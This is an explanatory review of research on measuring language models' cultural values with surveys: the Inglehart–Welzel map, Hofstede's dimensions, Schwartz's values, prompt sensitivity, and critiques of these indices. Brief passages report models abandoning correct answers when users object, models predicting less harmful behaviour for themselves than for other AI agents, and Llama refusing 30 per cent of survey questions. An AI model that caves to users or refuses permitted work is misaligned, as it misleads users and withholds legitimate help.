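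Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice, such as a father asking how to respond to a son who has come out as gay. Adding a sentence that named one of 12 countries, such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt", hardly changed the position behind the advice. For the countries with survey data, the position stayed the same in three-quarters of cases, and 60 per cent of the changes were toward the named country's average. Claude rarely (3.5 per cent of the time) told the user that the answer depended on their own culture or values.

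This test differs from asking a model to answer as an average Egyptian, which GPT-4o could do fairly well for some countries. A person who mentions living in Egypt hasn't asked for the majority Egyptian view, and a father seeking advice about his son may not share it. Another copy of Claude also scored the advice without seeing the request that prompted it, but its scores closely matched those of a human coder on a sample of 40 answers.

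## Whether survey answers reveal a model's values

Values questionnaires are useful with people because their answers tend to stay the same over time and correlate with their behaviour. Someone who says that God is very important in her life will probably say so again next month, and she is more likely than other people to attend services. A language model's answers may change when a researcher rewords the question, and they may have little to do with what the model writes when a user asks for advice. If so, the model's position on a map of countries' values would mostly describe how it fills in questionnaires.

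### Changes in wording and tone

Nguyen and Ahmad designed their replication of the Inglehart–Welzel map to measure how much a model's answers change. They asked twelve models the ten map questions under 30 instructions, each combining one of ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one neutral instruction ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

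Tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units, slightly more than the 2.2 units between the United States and Sweden on the published map. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. The comparison with countries is rough, because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from country averages, which spreads all the points further apart. On average across the models, the friendly and combative tones both pushed answers toward self-expression and secular-rational values, so the shifts weren't purely random.

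For each model and question, the researchers calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

The first two terms are the standard deviations of the model's answers across repeated runs and across instructions. The third is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. Suppose a model's answers to the God question vary by 0.4 across runs and 1.4 across instructions, while the models' averages vary by 1.5. The ratio is (0.4 + 1.4)/1.5, or 1.2, so the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

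The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Its median was highest for abortion, at 1.38, and lowest for the autonomy index, at 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality under 25 of the 29 other instructions, although most of its answers were only a point or two apart.

Nguyen and Ahmad call the ratio's denominator the "cultural signal", but it measures how much models differ from one another, not from countries. If every model rates homosexuality 9 or 10 out of 10, a little noise will push the ratio above 1, even though all the models' answers are far from Jordan's. With a high ratio, we can't safely call one model more secular than another, but the finding that all ten models with a position on the map leaned toward self-expression still holds.

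Stable answers aren't necessarily meaningful either. GPT-4o-mini gave some of the most stable answers in the study, yet its self-expression score of 6.05 was 2.4 units higher than any other model's.

### Reversed options and forced choices

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that changes in question format that shouldn't matter had large effects on models' answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of survey questions that Ryan and colleagues also used. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

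On a question with four options, adjacent options are 0.33 apart. A model that moves one option in the same direction on a third of the questions therefore shifts by about 0.114. That is enough to confuse two similar countries, but not two at opposite ends of the range, which are several standard deviations apart.

Khan and colleagues also tried a task closer to real use. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter, and the five models rated them. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings shifted the preference on long-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, and on indulgence by 0.49, but made almost no difference on power distance. Scores from models that reason before answering may therefore not be comparable with scores from models that answer directly.

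Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a "no preference" option, and GPT-4o chose it every time. When they removed the option, a ranking of countries reappeared. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that appears only when it is forced to choose, but that is very different from a firm conviction. The WVS question on trust also forces a choice, between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that one needs to be very careful.

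Models told to answer for a particular country did not answer like its people. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. This does not necessarily conflict with Tao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o came within 0.36 units of Jordan, because a model can match a country on two coordinates while differing on many of the answers behind them. Khan and colleagues conclude that narrow experiments can't support broad claims, not that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid.

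*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) reversed the options in the ten map questions. Its prompts described a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, so it tested imitation rather than default answers. In one example, GPT-4o plays a 52-year-old man from Berlin and rates the importance of God 6 out of 10. With the scale reversed, so that 10 means "not at all important", it answers 8, which equals 3 on the original scale.

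The researchers scored the models from 0 to 100 by how close their answers were to the survey answers. In English, reversing the options changed the scores by anything from −24 points, for GPT-4 as an American, to +19, for Mistral Large 2 as a Bangladeshi. With ten questions, a loss of 24 points is equivalent to turning more than two perfect matches into the worst possible answers. (Most of the published results for Bengali prompts repeat the English ones one column along, so only the English results are usable.)

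The order of options matters especially when researchers compare a base model with its tuned version, because some base models nearly always choose the first option. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results largely solves this problem.

### Questionnaires and replies to real requests

To test whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour, researchers need a measure of behaviour that covers the same values. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, built one from 104 requests that people had sent to chatbots, posted on Reddit or written to the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each request. Then 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. A reply counts as a measure of benevolence, for example, if people's benevolence scores correlate at 0.3 or higher with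 their similarity ratings for that reply.

Most datasets instead rely on a person or a model to judge which values a text expresses. When Han and colleagues checked samples from two such datasets against people's questionnaire scores, only 5 per cent of the items in one and 10 per cent in the other matched their labels. This is a reason to be cautious about DailyDilemmas and similar tests, in which GPT-4 decided which values were at stake.

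Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used the Value Portrait replies to test eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They gave each model the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire. They then measured how likely the model was to write each of the prepared replies. A model's score for a value c is

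score(c) = average over requests of [average of ln P(reply | request)]

where the inner average covers the replies linked to that value.

The two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74 across the eight models. The correlation between the questionnaire rankings and the reply probabilities was only 0.31 for the longer version and 0.28 for the shorter one. It varied a lot between models; for the longer version, it was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the 40-item questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

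The 0.74 is a generous standard of comparison because the 21-item questionnaire is a shortened version of the 40-item one. Length also affects the reply scores, as in Kim and Baek's study, because every extra token makes a reply less probable. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores averaged per token, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained significant.

Errors in the links between replies and values are a more serious problem. About 46 people rated each reply, and the researchers tested 520 replies against ten values. With samples that small, chance alone would produce roughly 110 positive correlations of 0.3 or more, and the dataset contains 286. Perhaps a third or more of the links are therefore due to chance, which would make any real agreement between the questionnaires and the replies look weaker than it is.

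The links still contain some information. Song and colleagues found that people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they would identify with, even for people whose ratings had not been used to establish the links. This shows that the questionnaire and the replies measure something in common in people. But because these people rated replies rather than writing them, the result doesn't show how well a questionnaire predicts what a person would write.

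### Recognising what an item measures

On the questionnaires, the models gave similar scores to items about the same value. In the 40-item version, the value an item measures explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's scores, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. It explained about 4 per cent of the variation in the reply probabilities, no better than chance. A model might rate all the benevolence items highly and still show no general preference for benevolent replies.

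Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer accordingly. An item about wanting to be rich is clearly about power, so a model that has learned to sound considerate can give it a low score. A reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing does not reveal what it measures in this way. When the researchers asked the models which value or personality trait an item measured, the models identified it well for the questionnaires (average F1 scores, which account for both missed and false identifications, of 0.69 to 0.83) and very badly for the replies (0.09).

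To test this explanation, they rewrote the questionnaire items to describe behaviour without naming the value. For instance, the item on wealth became one about a person who wants a growing bank balance and the kind of house and car that few people can afford. They did the same with a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits.

The personality results fit the explanation well. The share of variation explained by the trait fell in all eight models, from 49 to 24 per cent overall. For Schwartz's values, it fell only from 53 to 43 per cent. That share dropped in five of the eight models, and the change was not statistically significant. The rewriting may have been too mild, since the models could still identify most of the values (their F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.63). Agreement between the values questionnaire and the replies rose from 0.31 to 0.42, as expected if obvious wording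 had been distorting the answers.

Another possible reason for the drop is that concrete items are poorer measures of a general value, since someone can care about wealth without wanting an expensive car. People's answers to the rewritten items might also be less consistent.

### Base and tuned versions on both measures

Song and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of four models, two from Google and two from Alibaba. They gave both versions the same plain prompts and read the probabilities of the answer options in both orders. Some other comparisons are weaker because their prompts differ between versions. The table shows how questionnaire scores for two of Schwartz's values and for agreeableness, one of the Big Five traits, changed after tuning.

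| Model | Benevolence | Universalism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | +0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.34 |

The researchers count increases in 11 of the 12 cases, with an average of 0.88 points, although one of the 11 is only 0.003. The largest changes come from the smaller Gemma model, and without it the average increase is 0.60. Its base version was probably answering close to randomly, since the value behind an item explained 19 per cent of the variation in its answers, less than the 23 per cent expected by chance. The scores also aren't adjusted for a general tendency to agree, so a tuned model that rates every portrait as more like itself would score higher on benevolence without ranking it any higher relative to other values.

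In the reply probabilities, the scores for the same three qualities rose in seven cases and fell in five, and the average change was zero. Tuning still changed the replies. The researchers compared the patterns of change across all ten of Schwartz's values using cosine similarity, where 1 means that the same values rose and fell in the same proportions, 0 means that the patterns are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. The changes in replies were similar across models, with an average cosine of 0.78. But a model's changes in replies were nearly unrelated to its changes on the questionnaire, with an average cosine of −0.10.

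The similarity across models is evidence that tuning can move models from different developers in the same direction, but that direction may not concern values. All four models scored the same prepared replies, and tuning may have changed which writing styles they score highly. For instance, if the replies linked to power are blunter than the rest, a shift toward gentler prose would lower every model's score for power.

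The results of changing the questionnaire fit the idea that tuned models respond to obvious wording. With the original items, tuning raised the average share of variation explained by the value from 42 to 61 per cent, but with the rewritten items the share stayed at 45 per cent. The gain was smaller with the rewritten items in all four models, though four is a small sample.

If tuning mainly teaches a model to recognise survey questions and give respectable answers, its position on a values map can move a long way while its advice to users changes in a different way. Earlier survey comparisons of base and tuned models would then have measured a real effect of tuning, but would be weak evidence about the values in the models' ordinary replies.

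### Personas and predictions about oneself

The gap between questionnaires and replies also affects simulations of people. Song and colleagues told seven of their models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a man, a woman, or someone right-wing or left-wing. On the 40-item questionnaire, the shifts in the models' values resembled the ways real Europeans in these groups differ from the average, with a mean cosine of 0.60. For values measured from reply probabilities, the mean cosine was −0.03, which indicates almost no similarity on average.

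In the replies, the cosine was −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one. Men's and women's actual differences from the average are nearly opposite, so the models' replies must have shifted in roughly the same direction for both personas. Right-wing and left-wing personas gave similar results (−0.69 and 0.65). Apparently any persona changed the replies, but which persona made little difference. A model that imitates Jordanians well on a survey may therefore not give advice as a Jordanian would.

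Larger models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks unrelated to cultural values, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well (0.28). They also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

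Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave rather than knowledge of themselves. If the same is true of values, models from different developers could give similar survey answers because they share an idea of what an assistant should say. However, predicting how often a behaviour occurs is a different task from rating the importance of God. The researchers also cite other studies in which stated values did predict behaviour in particular settings.

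### Scenarios instead of survey questions

One alternative is to replace each survey question with a choice in a specific situation. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, made 600 such scenarios from the ten map questions, set in families, workplaces and legal disputes. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. The researchers don't use the model's written answer. They read the scores it assigns to the letters A and B, its logits, and calculate

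P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

where z₊ is the logit of the secular or self-expressive option and z₋ that of its opposite. They then stretch P to the scale of the original survey question to place the model on the map.

One study tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. On direct survey questions, the models leaned toward secular and self-expression values, but some answers were unusable or evasive. When prompts described a country's values in detail, Llama refused 30 per cent of the questions, and 40 per cent of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. When the study used scenarios instead of direct questions, all three models leaned further toward secular and self-expression values. By default, they were 1.7 to 2.1 units from Denmark in cultural value space, 2.5 to 3.7 from India and 2.7 to 3.9 from Mexico.

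The scoring probably exaggerates this move. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the accepting option in scenarios about homosexuality. On the survey's scale from 1 to 10, that becomes 1 + 9 × 0.95 = 9.55, which is higher than any country's average in Pourdavood's comparison. The same model might have answered 8 if asked directly. The scenarios also leave out a neutral option, so Khan and colleagues' objection to forced choices applies to them.

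Dang and colleagues checked the scenarios with people, which few studies of this kind do. They asked 65 Vietnamese respondents both the direct questions and a sample of the scenarios. The two kinds of answer were significantly correlated on six of the ten topics, most strongly on the importance of God (0.65). But the correlation for trust, one of the six, was negative (−0.30), so people who gave more trusting survey answers apparently chose the trusting option less often. Happiness, national pride, petitions and the choice between national aims showed no significant correlation. The scenarios therefore measure some parts of the map much better than others.

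The researchers also changed the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for options at opposite ends of one axis, then added this average to the model's hidden states as it answered. Moving a model along one axis also moved it along the other by roughly three-quarters as much. Countries' scores on the two axes are also correlated, at 0.47. Training that makes a model more self-expressive might therefore make it more secular as a side effect, although finished models differ too widely on the secular axis for this to be a fixed rule.

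Han and colleagues also used the Value Portrait replies as a questionnaire, asking 44 models how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. The requests are more realistic than survey items, but the models' ratings are still self-reports. People in most societies also rank benevolence high and power low. The low scores for tradition fit better with the secular lean on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

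Evidence for a common lean comes from more than questionnaires. In English, nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave secular and self-expressive answers to everyday requests, which contained no survey question for a model to recognise. Bhatia and colleagues also used free-text answers to show that SFT can change a model's opinions.

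## Objections to Hofstede's dimensions and what they mean for models

Even if a chat model answered the VSM13 consistently, and its answers matched its advice to users, its scores would be only as meaningful as Hofstede's indices. Social scientists have argued about these indices since the 1980s. Several of their objections are more serious when the respondent is a model, and Hofstede's best replies depend on conditions that a model can't meet.

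### IBM employees and nations

In a 2002 critique in the journal *Human Relations*, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney objected, among other things, to drawing conclusions about national cultures from the employees of one company, IBM. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) note in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* that Hofstede's respondents were mostly well-educated, well-paid men in white-collar jobs. Some samples were also tiny. The scores for the Arab-speaking region come from 141 people in seven countries.

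Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between national cultures, and that any set of equivalent samples can reveal these. He argued that IBM's employees were unusually well matched from one country to the next. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne, he had also put some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries, who worked for other organisations, and had found the same major differences between countries. By 2001 he counted more than 400 significant correlations between his country scores and other data.

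This reply works if IBM employees differ from their compatriots by about the same amount in every country. Suppose two nations would score 60 and 30 on individualism if everyone took part. If IBM employees score 10 points higher than other people in both countries, the samples give 70 and 40, which preserves the 30-point gap. But if IBM hires fairly typical people in the first country and a westernised elite in the second, the samples might give 65 and 55, a gap of only 10 points. The outside correlations suggest that such distortions didn't ruin the scores as a whole, although a count of successes leaves out any correlations that researchers looked for and failed to find.

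Hofstede's defence of the IBM data creates a problem for anyone who scores a model, because it depends on matched samples, groups alike in everything except nationality. He later criticised Fischer and Al-Issa for ignoring this condition. They had given an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 students in the United Arab Emirates and were surprised that the scores differed from IBM's for the Arab region. Hofstede replied that the two samples were not comparable, and that they should have been surprised only if the scores had been similar. He wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but should not be expected to reproduce the published scores.

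A chat model has no age, occupation or employer, so it cannot be matched with any group of people. Comparing a model's scores with the published American scores is therefore the kind of comparison Hofstede rejected, and a model is even less like an IBM employee than a student in Sharjah is. Researchers surveying people could partly solve the problem by including some countries from the published table and choosing the constant C so that the new scores for those countries match the published ones. A study that surveys only models cannot do this because it has no new country scores to match.

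### Dimensions that did not replicate

Michael Minkov, who wrote the VSM13 manual with Hofstede, tested the whole framework on existing data and a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. The respondents came from probability samples rather than one company. Minkov (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, kept some of the dimensions and rejected others:

| Dimension | Minkov's conclusion |
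|---|---|
| Individualism | Robust, but needs a new index to replace the 50-year-old one |
| Power distance | Part of individualism–collectivism, not a separate dimension |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Unreliable, and doesn't predict trust, innovation or a preference for safe jobs |
| Masculinity | Incoherent, because "masculine" and "feminine" goals rise and fall together |
| Long-term orientation | Useful after a radical redesign |

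He concluded that uncertainty avoidance and masculinity are artefacts of the IBM data, and proposed a model with only two dimensions, individualism and the redesigned long-term orientation.

Hofstede had already conceded part of this in his reply to McSweeney, where he wrote that replications usually confirm most of the dimensions but not always the same ones. The Culture Factor, formerly Hofstede Insights, publishes the current country scores and has also accepted part of Minkov's revision. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it updated the scores for individualism and long-term orientation in October 2023. It kept the masculinity scores but renamed the dimension "Motivation towards Achievement and Success".

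The update greatly reduced the American individualism score. The Culture Factor suggests that rising inequality may be one cause, and that the old score may have been too high because IBM's American sample was mostly white. By offering the second explanation, The Culture Factor concedes that McSweeney's point may hold for at least one country.

Luther and Brown calculated their distances with the old American individualism score of 91. If the new score is 30 points lower, DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 104, would be 82 points from the United States instead of 52. Claude Opus 4, which scored 26, would be 84 points away instead of 114. The difference between the two models' distances would shrink from 62 points to 2 with the same answers.

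Some placements also depend on the two dimensions that Minkov rejects. If we leave these out of Luther and Brown's totals, GPT-4's nearest country changes from Iran to Japan, 23 points away. Llama 3.1's changes from Iran to India, and Claude Opus 4 is about equally far from Iran (88) and the United States (89). The two DeepSeek models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are still nearest to the United States. The reduced totals still include power distance and individualism separately, so they count the same difference twice if Minkov is right that the two are one dimension.

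### Questions that do not go together

Gerlach and Eriksson tested the VSM13 by including its questions for individualism, power distance and indulgence in a survey of 22,863 people in 57 countries, about four-fifths of them students.

If four questions measure one dimension, countries that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha summarises how far this is true. For four standardised questions with an average correlation of r between them,

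α = 4r / (1 + 3r)

Alpha is 1 when the questions always move together and 0 when they are unrelated on average. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, which requires an average correlation of about 0.37. The table gives the alphas that Gerlach and Eriksson found, the average correlations that these imply, and the correlations between their country scores and the official ones.

| Index | Alpha | Implied average correlation between questions | Correlation with official scores |
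|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Answers to the four individualism questions are almost uncorrelated across countries, and answers to the power distance questions tend to correlate negatively with one another. Only one power distance question, on whether people should avoid having two bosses, correlates fairly well with the official scores (0.54). It is also the only one of the four that resembles a question in the original IBM set.

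Hofstede died in 2020, before this study appeared, but he had answered the same complaint about an earlier version of the questionnaire. He argued that the scales must be reliable because the country scores were valid. He also argued that poorly matched samples could explain the bad results. To test the second argument, Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the analysis with only female students aged 18 to 28. The alphas were still low, at 0.13 for individualism, −0.34 for power distance and 0.37 for indulgence. Their samples also seem to reflect national differences in general. On the autonomy index, which is based on the qualities people want in children, their country averages correlated at 0.65 with the World Values Survey's.

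A more basic flaw in the first argument is that its evidence of validity concerns the older country scores, which mostly came from different questions. Even an index that usefully combines unrelated things, as some do, should agree with other measures of what it is meant to measure, and these three indices hardly do. The study's main weakness is that many of the students had little work experience, while most of the questions are about jobs and bosses.

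Luther and Brown's default scores for individualism range from 7 for Mistral Large to 104 for DeepSeek-V3.1. That gap is wider than the 71 points between China and the United States, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is far more individualist in any broad sense. Mistral's score is just the constant C, so its answers to the four questions cancelled out. Across all models and country prompts, the average answers to 10 of the 24 questions varied by little more than one point. Luther and Brown attribute most of the differences on each dimension to one or two questions. For long-term orientation, an important one was how proud people are of their country.

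Answers to the questions behind an index don't correlate well enough for one to be even a rough guide to the others, so a model's score may reflect little more than its answer to a single question, though the index's name suggests something much broader. The formula can also move the score in the wrong direction. A model gets a higher individualism score if it says that time for personal life is important, but the countries where people cared most about this had, if anything, slightly lower official scores.

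### Country averages and single respondents

Hofstede designed his indices to compare countries. A pattern between country averages need not hold among the people in those countries, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. In the following invented example, four people in each of three countries rate the importance of job security and of having a job that their family respects:

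| Country | Answers (security, respect) | Averages | Correlation within the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 |
| B | (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 |
| C | (3, 3), (3, 4), (4, 3), (4, 4) | 3.5 and 3.5 | 0 |

The average ratings of security and respect correlate perfectly across the three countries, but within each country, knowing how someone rates security doesn't help predict how they rate respect. If we keep only the two people in each country who gave different answers to the two questions, the country averages stay the same, but the correlation within each country becomes −1.

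In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls that he first tried to analyse the IBM data across individuals and found, after a long struggle, that they made much more sense as country averages. *On the misuse of national culture dimensions* (Brewer and Venaik, 2012) concludes that the dimensions do not exist at the individual level. Hofstede agreed with his critics about this. The *Contact* page of his website compares an individual's culture score to a person's "average age", which only a group can have. It also warns against computing scores for a single country with nothing to compare it to.

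If a model is like one respondent, it therefore can't have a Hofstede score. Luther and Brown instead treat each combination of a model and a prompt as a population, with its 50 runs as the respondents.

The VSM13 manual recommends 50 respondents per country and sets a minimum of 20. Twenty runs of one model reach that number, but they are repeated draws from the same probabilities, not answers from people with different upbringings, jobs and families. If a model answers 2 with a probability of 0.9 and 3 with a probability of 0.1, its average answer is 2.1. More runs estimate that average more precisely, but they don't make the sample more representative of anyone.

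Luther and Brown also asked each question separately, with its own random seed, so each of their 50 "respondents" is a set of 24 unrelated draws. A model that rated job security highly in one run was no more likely to rate family respect highly in the same run. The averages are still correct, but the answers lack the correlations found in a human population.

A third option is to treat each model as one case, as Hofstede treated each country, and look for patterns across many models. Answers to the four individualism questions might correlate more strongly across models than across countries, or the models might differ on dimensions of their own. Until someone establishes what patterns exist across models, using labels such as "power distance" for them applies a pattern found among nations to a group where it may not exist.

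### Variation within countries

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in values was within countries rather than between them.

Differences between countries can be real even when most of the variation is within them. Suppose individuals within each country have a standard deviation of 2, while country averages have a standard deviation of 1. The variances are then 4 and 1, so 80% of the total is within countries. With 400 respondents per country, the standard error of each average is 0.1, so a survey can easily tell most countries apart. Hofstede accepted that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but considered them better than nothing because they are usually the only ones available for comparison.

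Inferring a country from a set of answers is much harder. In this example, a 2-point gap between two countries' averages is large. But if individual scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country will still outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about 24 per cent of the time. Many people in the lower-scoring country therefore give answers typical of the higher-scoring one.

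Calling a model "American" involves this harder inference. A model near the American average is also near the answers of many people in India and Brazil, and it may be far from those of many Americans. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. A model trained on the writing of educated office workers might score much like educated office workers in several countries, but a table of national averages would still match it to one of those countries.

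### An ideal job for a model

Twelve of the 24 questions determine power distance, individualism and masculinity, and most of these ask about work. The wording from Geert Hofstede BV begins, "Please think of an ideal job, disregarding your present job, if you have one." A student can imagine having too little time for her family, but a model has no home life and can't lose its income, so it's unclear what its rating of job security refers to.

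Researchers can get an answer anyway by telling the model to respond as a person, but the answer then depends on which person the model imitates. Luther and Brown told each model that it was an average person and changed some of the questions. They asked "Is the average person happy?" instead of asking whether the respondent is happy. They made similar changes to all four indulgence questions, three of the four on long-term orientation and two of the four on uncertainty avoidance.

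The human country scores combine what people report about themselves, whereas these models estimated what other people are like. A happy person may think that most people are unhappy, so the two kinds of answer would differ even if a model shared all the values of the people surveyed. Comparisons between countries have a milder form of this problem, because the same question may not measure the same thing in every group.

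A model's answers about an ideal job could still be useful if they predicted its behaviour elsewhere. Hofstede himself said that values and dimensions are constructs that don't exist, and that researchers should drop them once they stop explaining and predicting behaviour. If power distance scores meet this standard, a model with a high score should be less likely than one with a low score to advise a junior employee to challenge her manager. Researchers could test this directly by asking models for career advice, as real users do.

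### Comparisons that survive

Comparing two checkpoints of one model on the same questions avoids many of these problems. It needs no matched group of people and no published country score, and the constant C cancels out. If the base model can handle the format, a change in its answers after tuning reflects a real change in how it responds to those questions.

Researchers should report the answers to individual questions as well as the index, because quite different changes in the answers can produce the same change in the index. A model's power distance score rises by 35 points if it rates being consulted one step less important, or if it rates having a boss it can respect one step more important.

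The experiments by Dierking and colleagues show how Hofstede's dimensions can be useful even if they don't describe nations accurately. The experiments needed only a clear contrast between the two actions offered in each question, so it didn't matter whether planning a trip in detail is more typical of Japan than of the United States. Dierking and colleagues also repeated their SFT experiments with questions from Pew opinion surveys, where the opposing sides were the majority positions of two demographic groups.

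Researchers can also reasonably change only the nationality in a prompt and compare the resulting score differences with those between countries. This is the closest a model can come to Hofstede's matched samples. In the older published scores, Japan is 45 points below the United States on individualism. In Luther and Brown's results, the gap was 55 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 92 for GPT-5, while Llama 3.1 gave the two countries the same score and Mistral Large put Japan 9 points above. Like any prompts that name a country, these test a model's knowledge of nations rather than its default values.

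An index score is not a good reason to call a model American. The best candidate is DeepSeek-V3.1, which is nearest to the United States with or without the dimensions that Minkov rejects. But Luther and Brown compared it with just six countries, of which only the United States is English-speaking, and they used a US score that its publisher has since lowered.

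## Objections to the Inglehart–Welzel map and Schwartz's values

The Inglehart–Welzel map avoids several of the objections to Hofstede's indices because its country positions come from samples of whole populations rather than one company's employees, and anyone can recalculate them from the survey data. Its critics raise a more basic objection, that the ten questions may not measure the same thing in Jordan as in Sweden. If they don't, part of the distance between the two countries, and between a model and either country, doesn't reflect a difference in values.

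### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

Survey researchers call the condition in question measurement equivalence, or measurement invariance. They usually test for it with a simple account of how people's answers depend on the value behind a question:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose value is zero, and the error is the part of the answer specific to that person on that day.

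Boris Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) distinguishes three levels of equivalence between countries, each stricter than the last. The first requires the same structure, so if acceptance of divorce and homosexuality reflect one value in Sweden, they must both reflect it in Jordan. The second adds equal loadings, so that a one-unit difference in the value changes the answer to each question by the same amount in every country. The third adds equal intercepts, so that people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average wherever they live. By this standard, countries' averages can be compared only if all three levels hold.

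Unequal intercepts can make two countries with the same values appear to differ. Suppose people in both countries average 4 on an underlying scale of tolerance, and the loading is 1 in both. The first country's questionnaire asks whether divorce is justifiable. The intercept there is 1, so the average answer is 5. In the second country, the translator chose a word closer to "forgivable", and people call divorce forgivable more readily than justifiable. The intercept there is 2.5, so the average answer is 6.5 and the second country looks 1.5 points more tolerant.

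When the loadings are unequal, the size of the false gap depends on the level of the value. If the loadings are 1 and 0.5 and both intercepts are 1, the gap grows from zero at a tolerance of 0 to 2 points at a tolerance of 4.

Nobody can observe the underlying value directly, so researchers look for bias by comparing answers to several questions about it. If one country scores 1.5 points higher than another on divorce but the same on abortion and homosexuality, the divorce question probably works differently in the two countries. But if something raises one country's scores on all three questions equally, researchers can't distinguish it from a real difference in values by this method.

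### Scales that fail the tests

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations from the World Values Survey*, tested both axes of the map and two newer scales, including Welzel's index of emancipative values, the successor to self-expression values. Sokolov reports that they concluded the scales are mostly comparable only among a small number of rich Western societies. Their test of Welzel's index covered only four of his ten cultural zones, and three of those four had only one country each.

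Sokolov repeated the test on all ten zones. The index has twelve questions in four groups: autonomy (wanting children to be independent and imaginative rather than obedient), choice (accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality), equality between men and women, and voice (free speech and a say in decisions). In every zone, at least one question had a loading below 0.3, the usual minimum, or no significant loading. The index therefore failed the test at the first level, and its structure differed even between the richest Western zones.

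Only the choice questions did better. They failed the strict tests of equal loadings and intercepts, but mostly passed a more lenient test that allows small differences between countries. The main exceptions were Muslim countries, including Jordan, Morocco and Pakistan, where acceptance of homosexuality was only weakly related to acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov attributes this to Islamic law, which forbids homosexual acts outright but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances.

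Two of the three choice questions, on abortion and homosexuality, are also used in the map, though on different axes. A model's answers to them are therefore easier to compare with countries' averages than its answers about child-rearing or national aims.

### Welzel and Inglehart's defence

Welzel and Inglehart accept that individuals' answers to their questions are only weakly correlated with each other, but they don't think this matters. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they argue that patterns among country averages exist in their own right, and that the only test of whether an index measures something real is how it correlates with other variables. Across about 100 countries, their value scales account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in dozens of indicators of development, cultural legacy and institutional performance.

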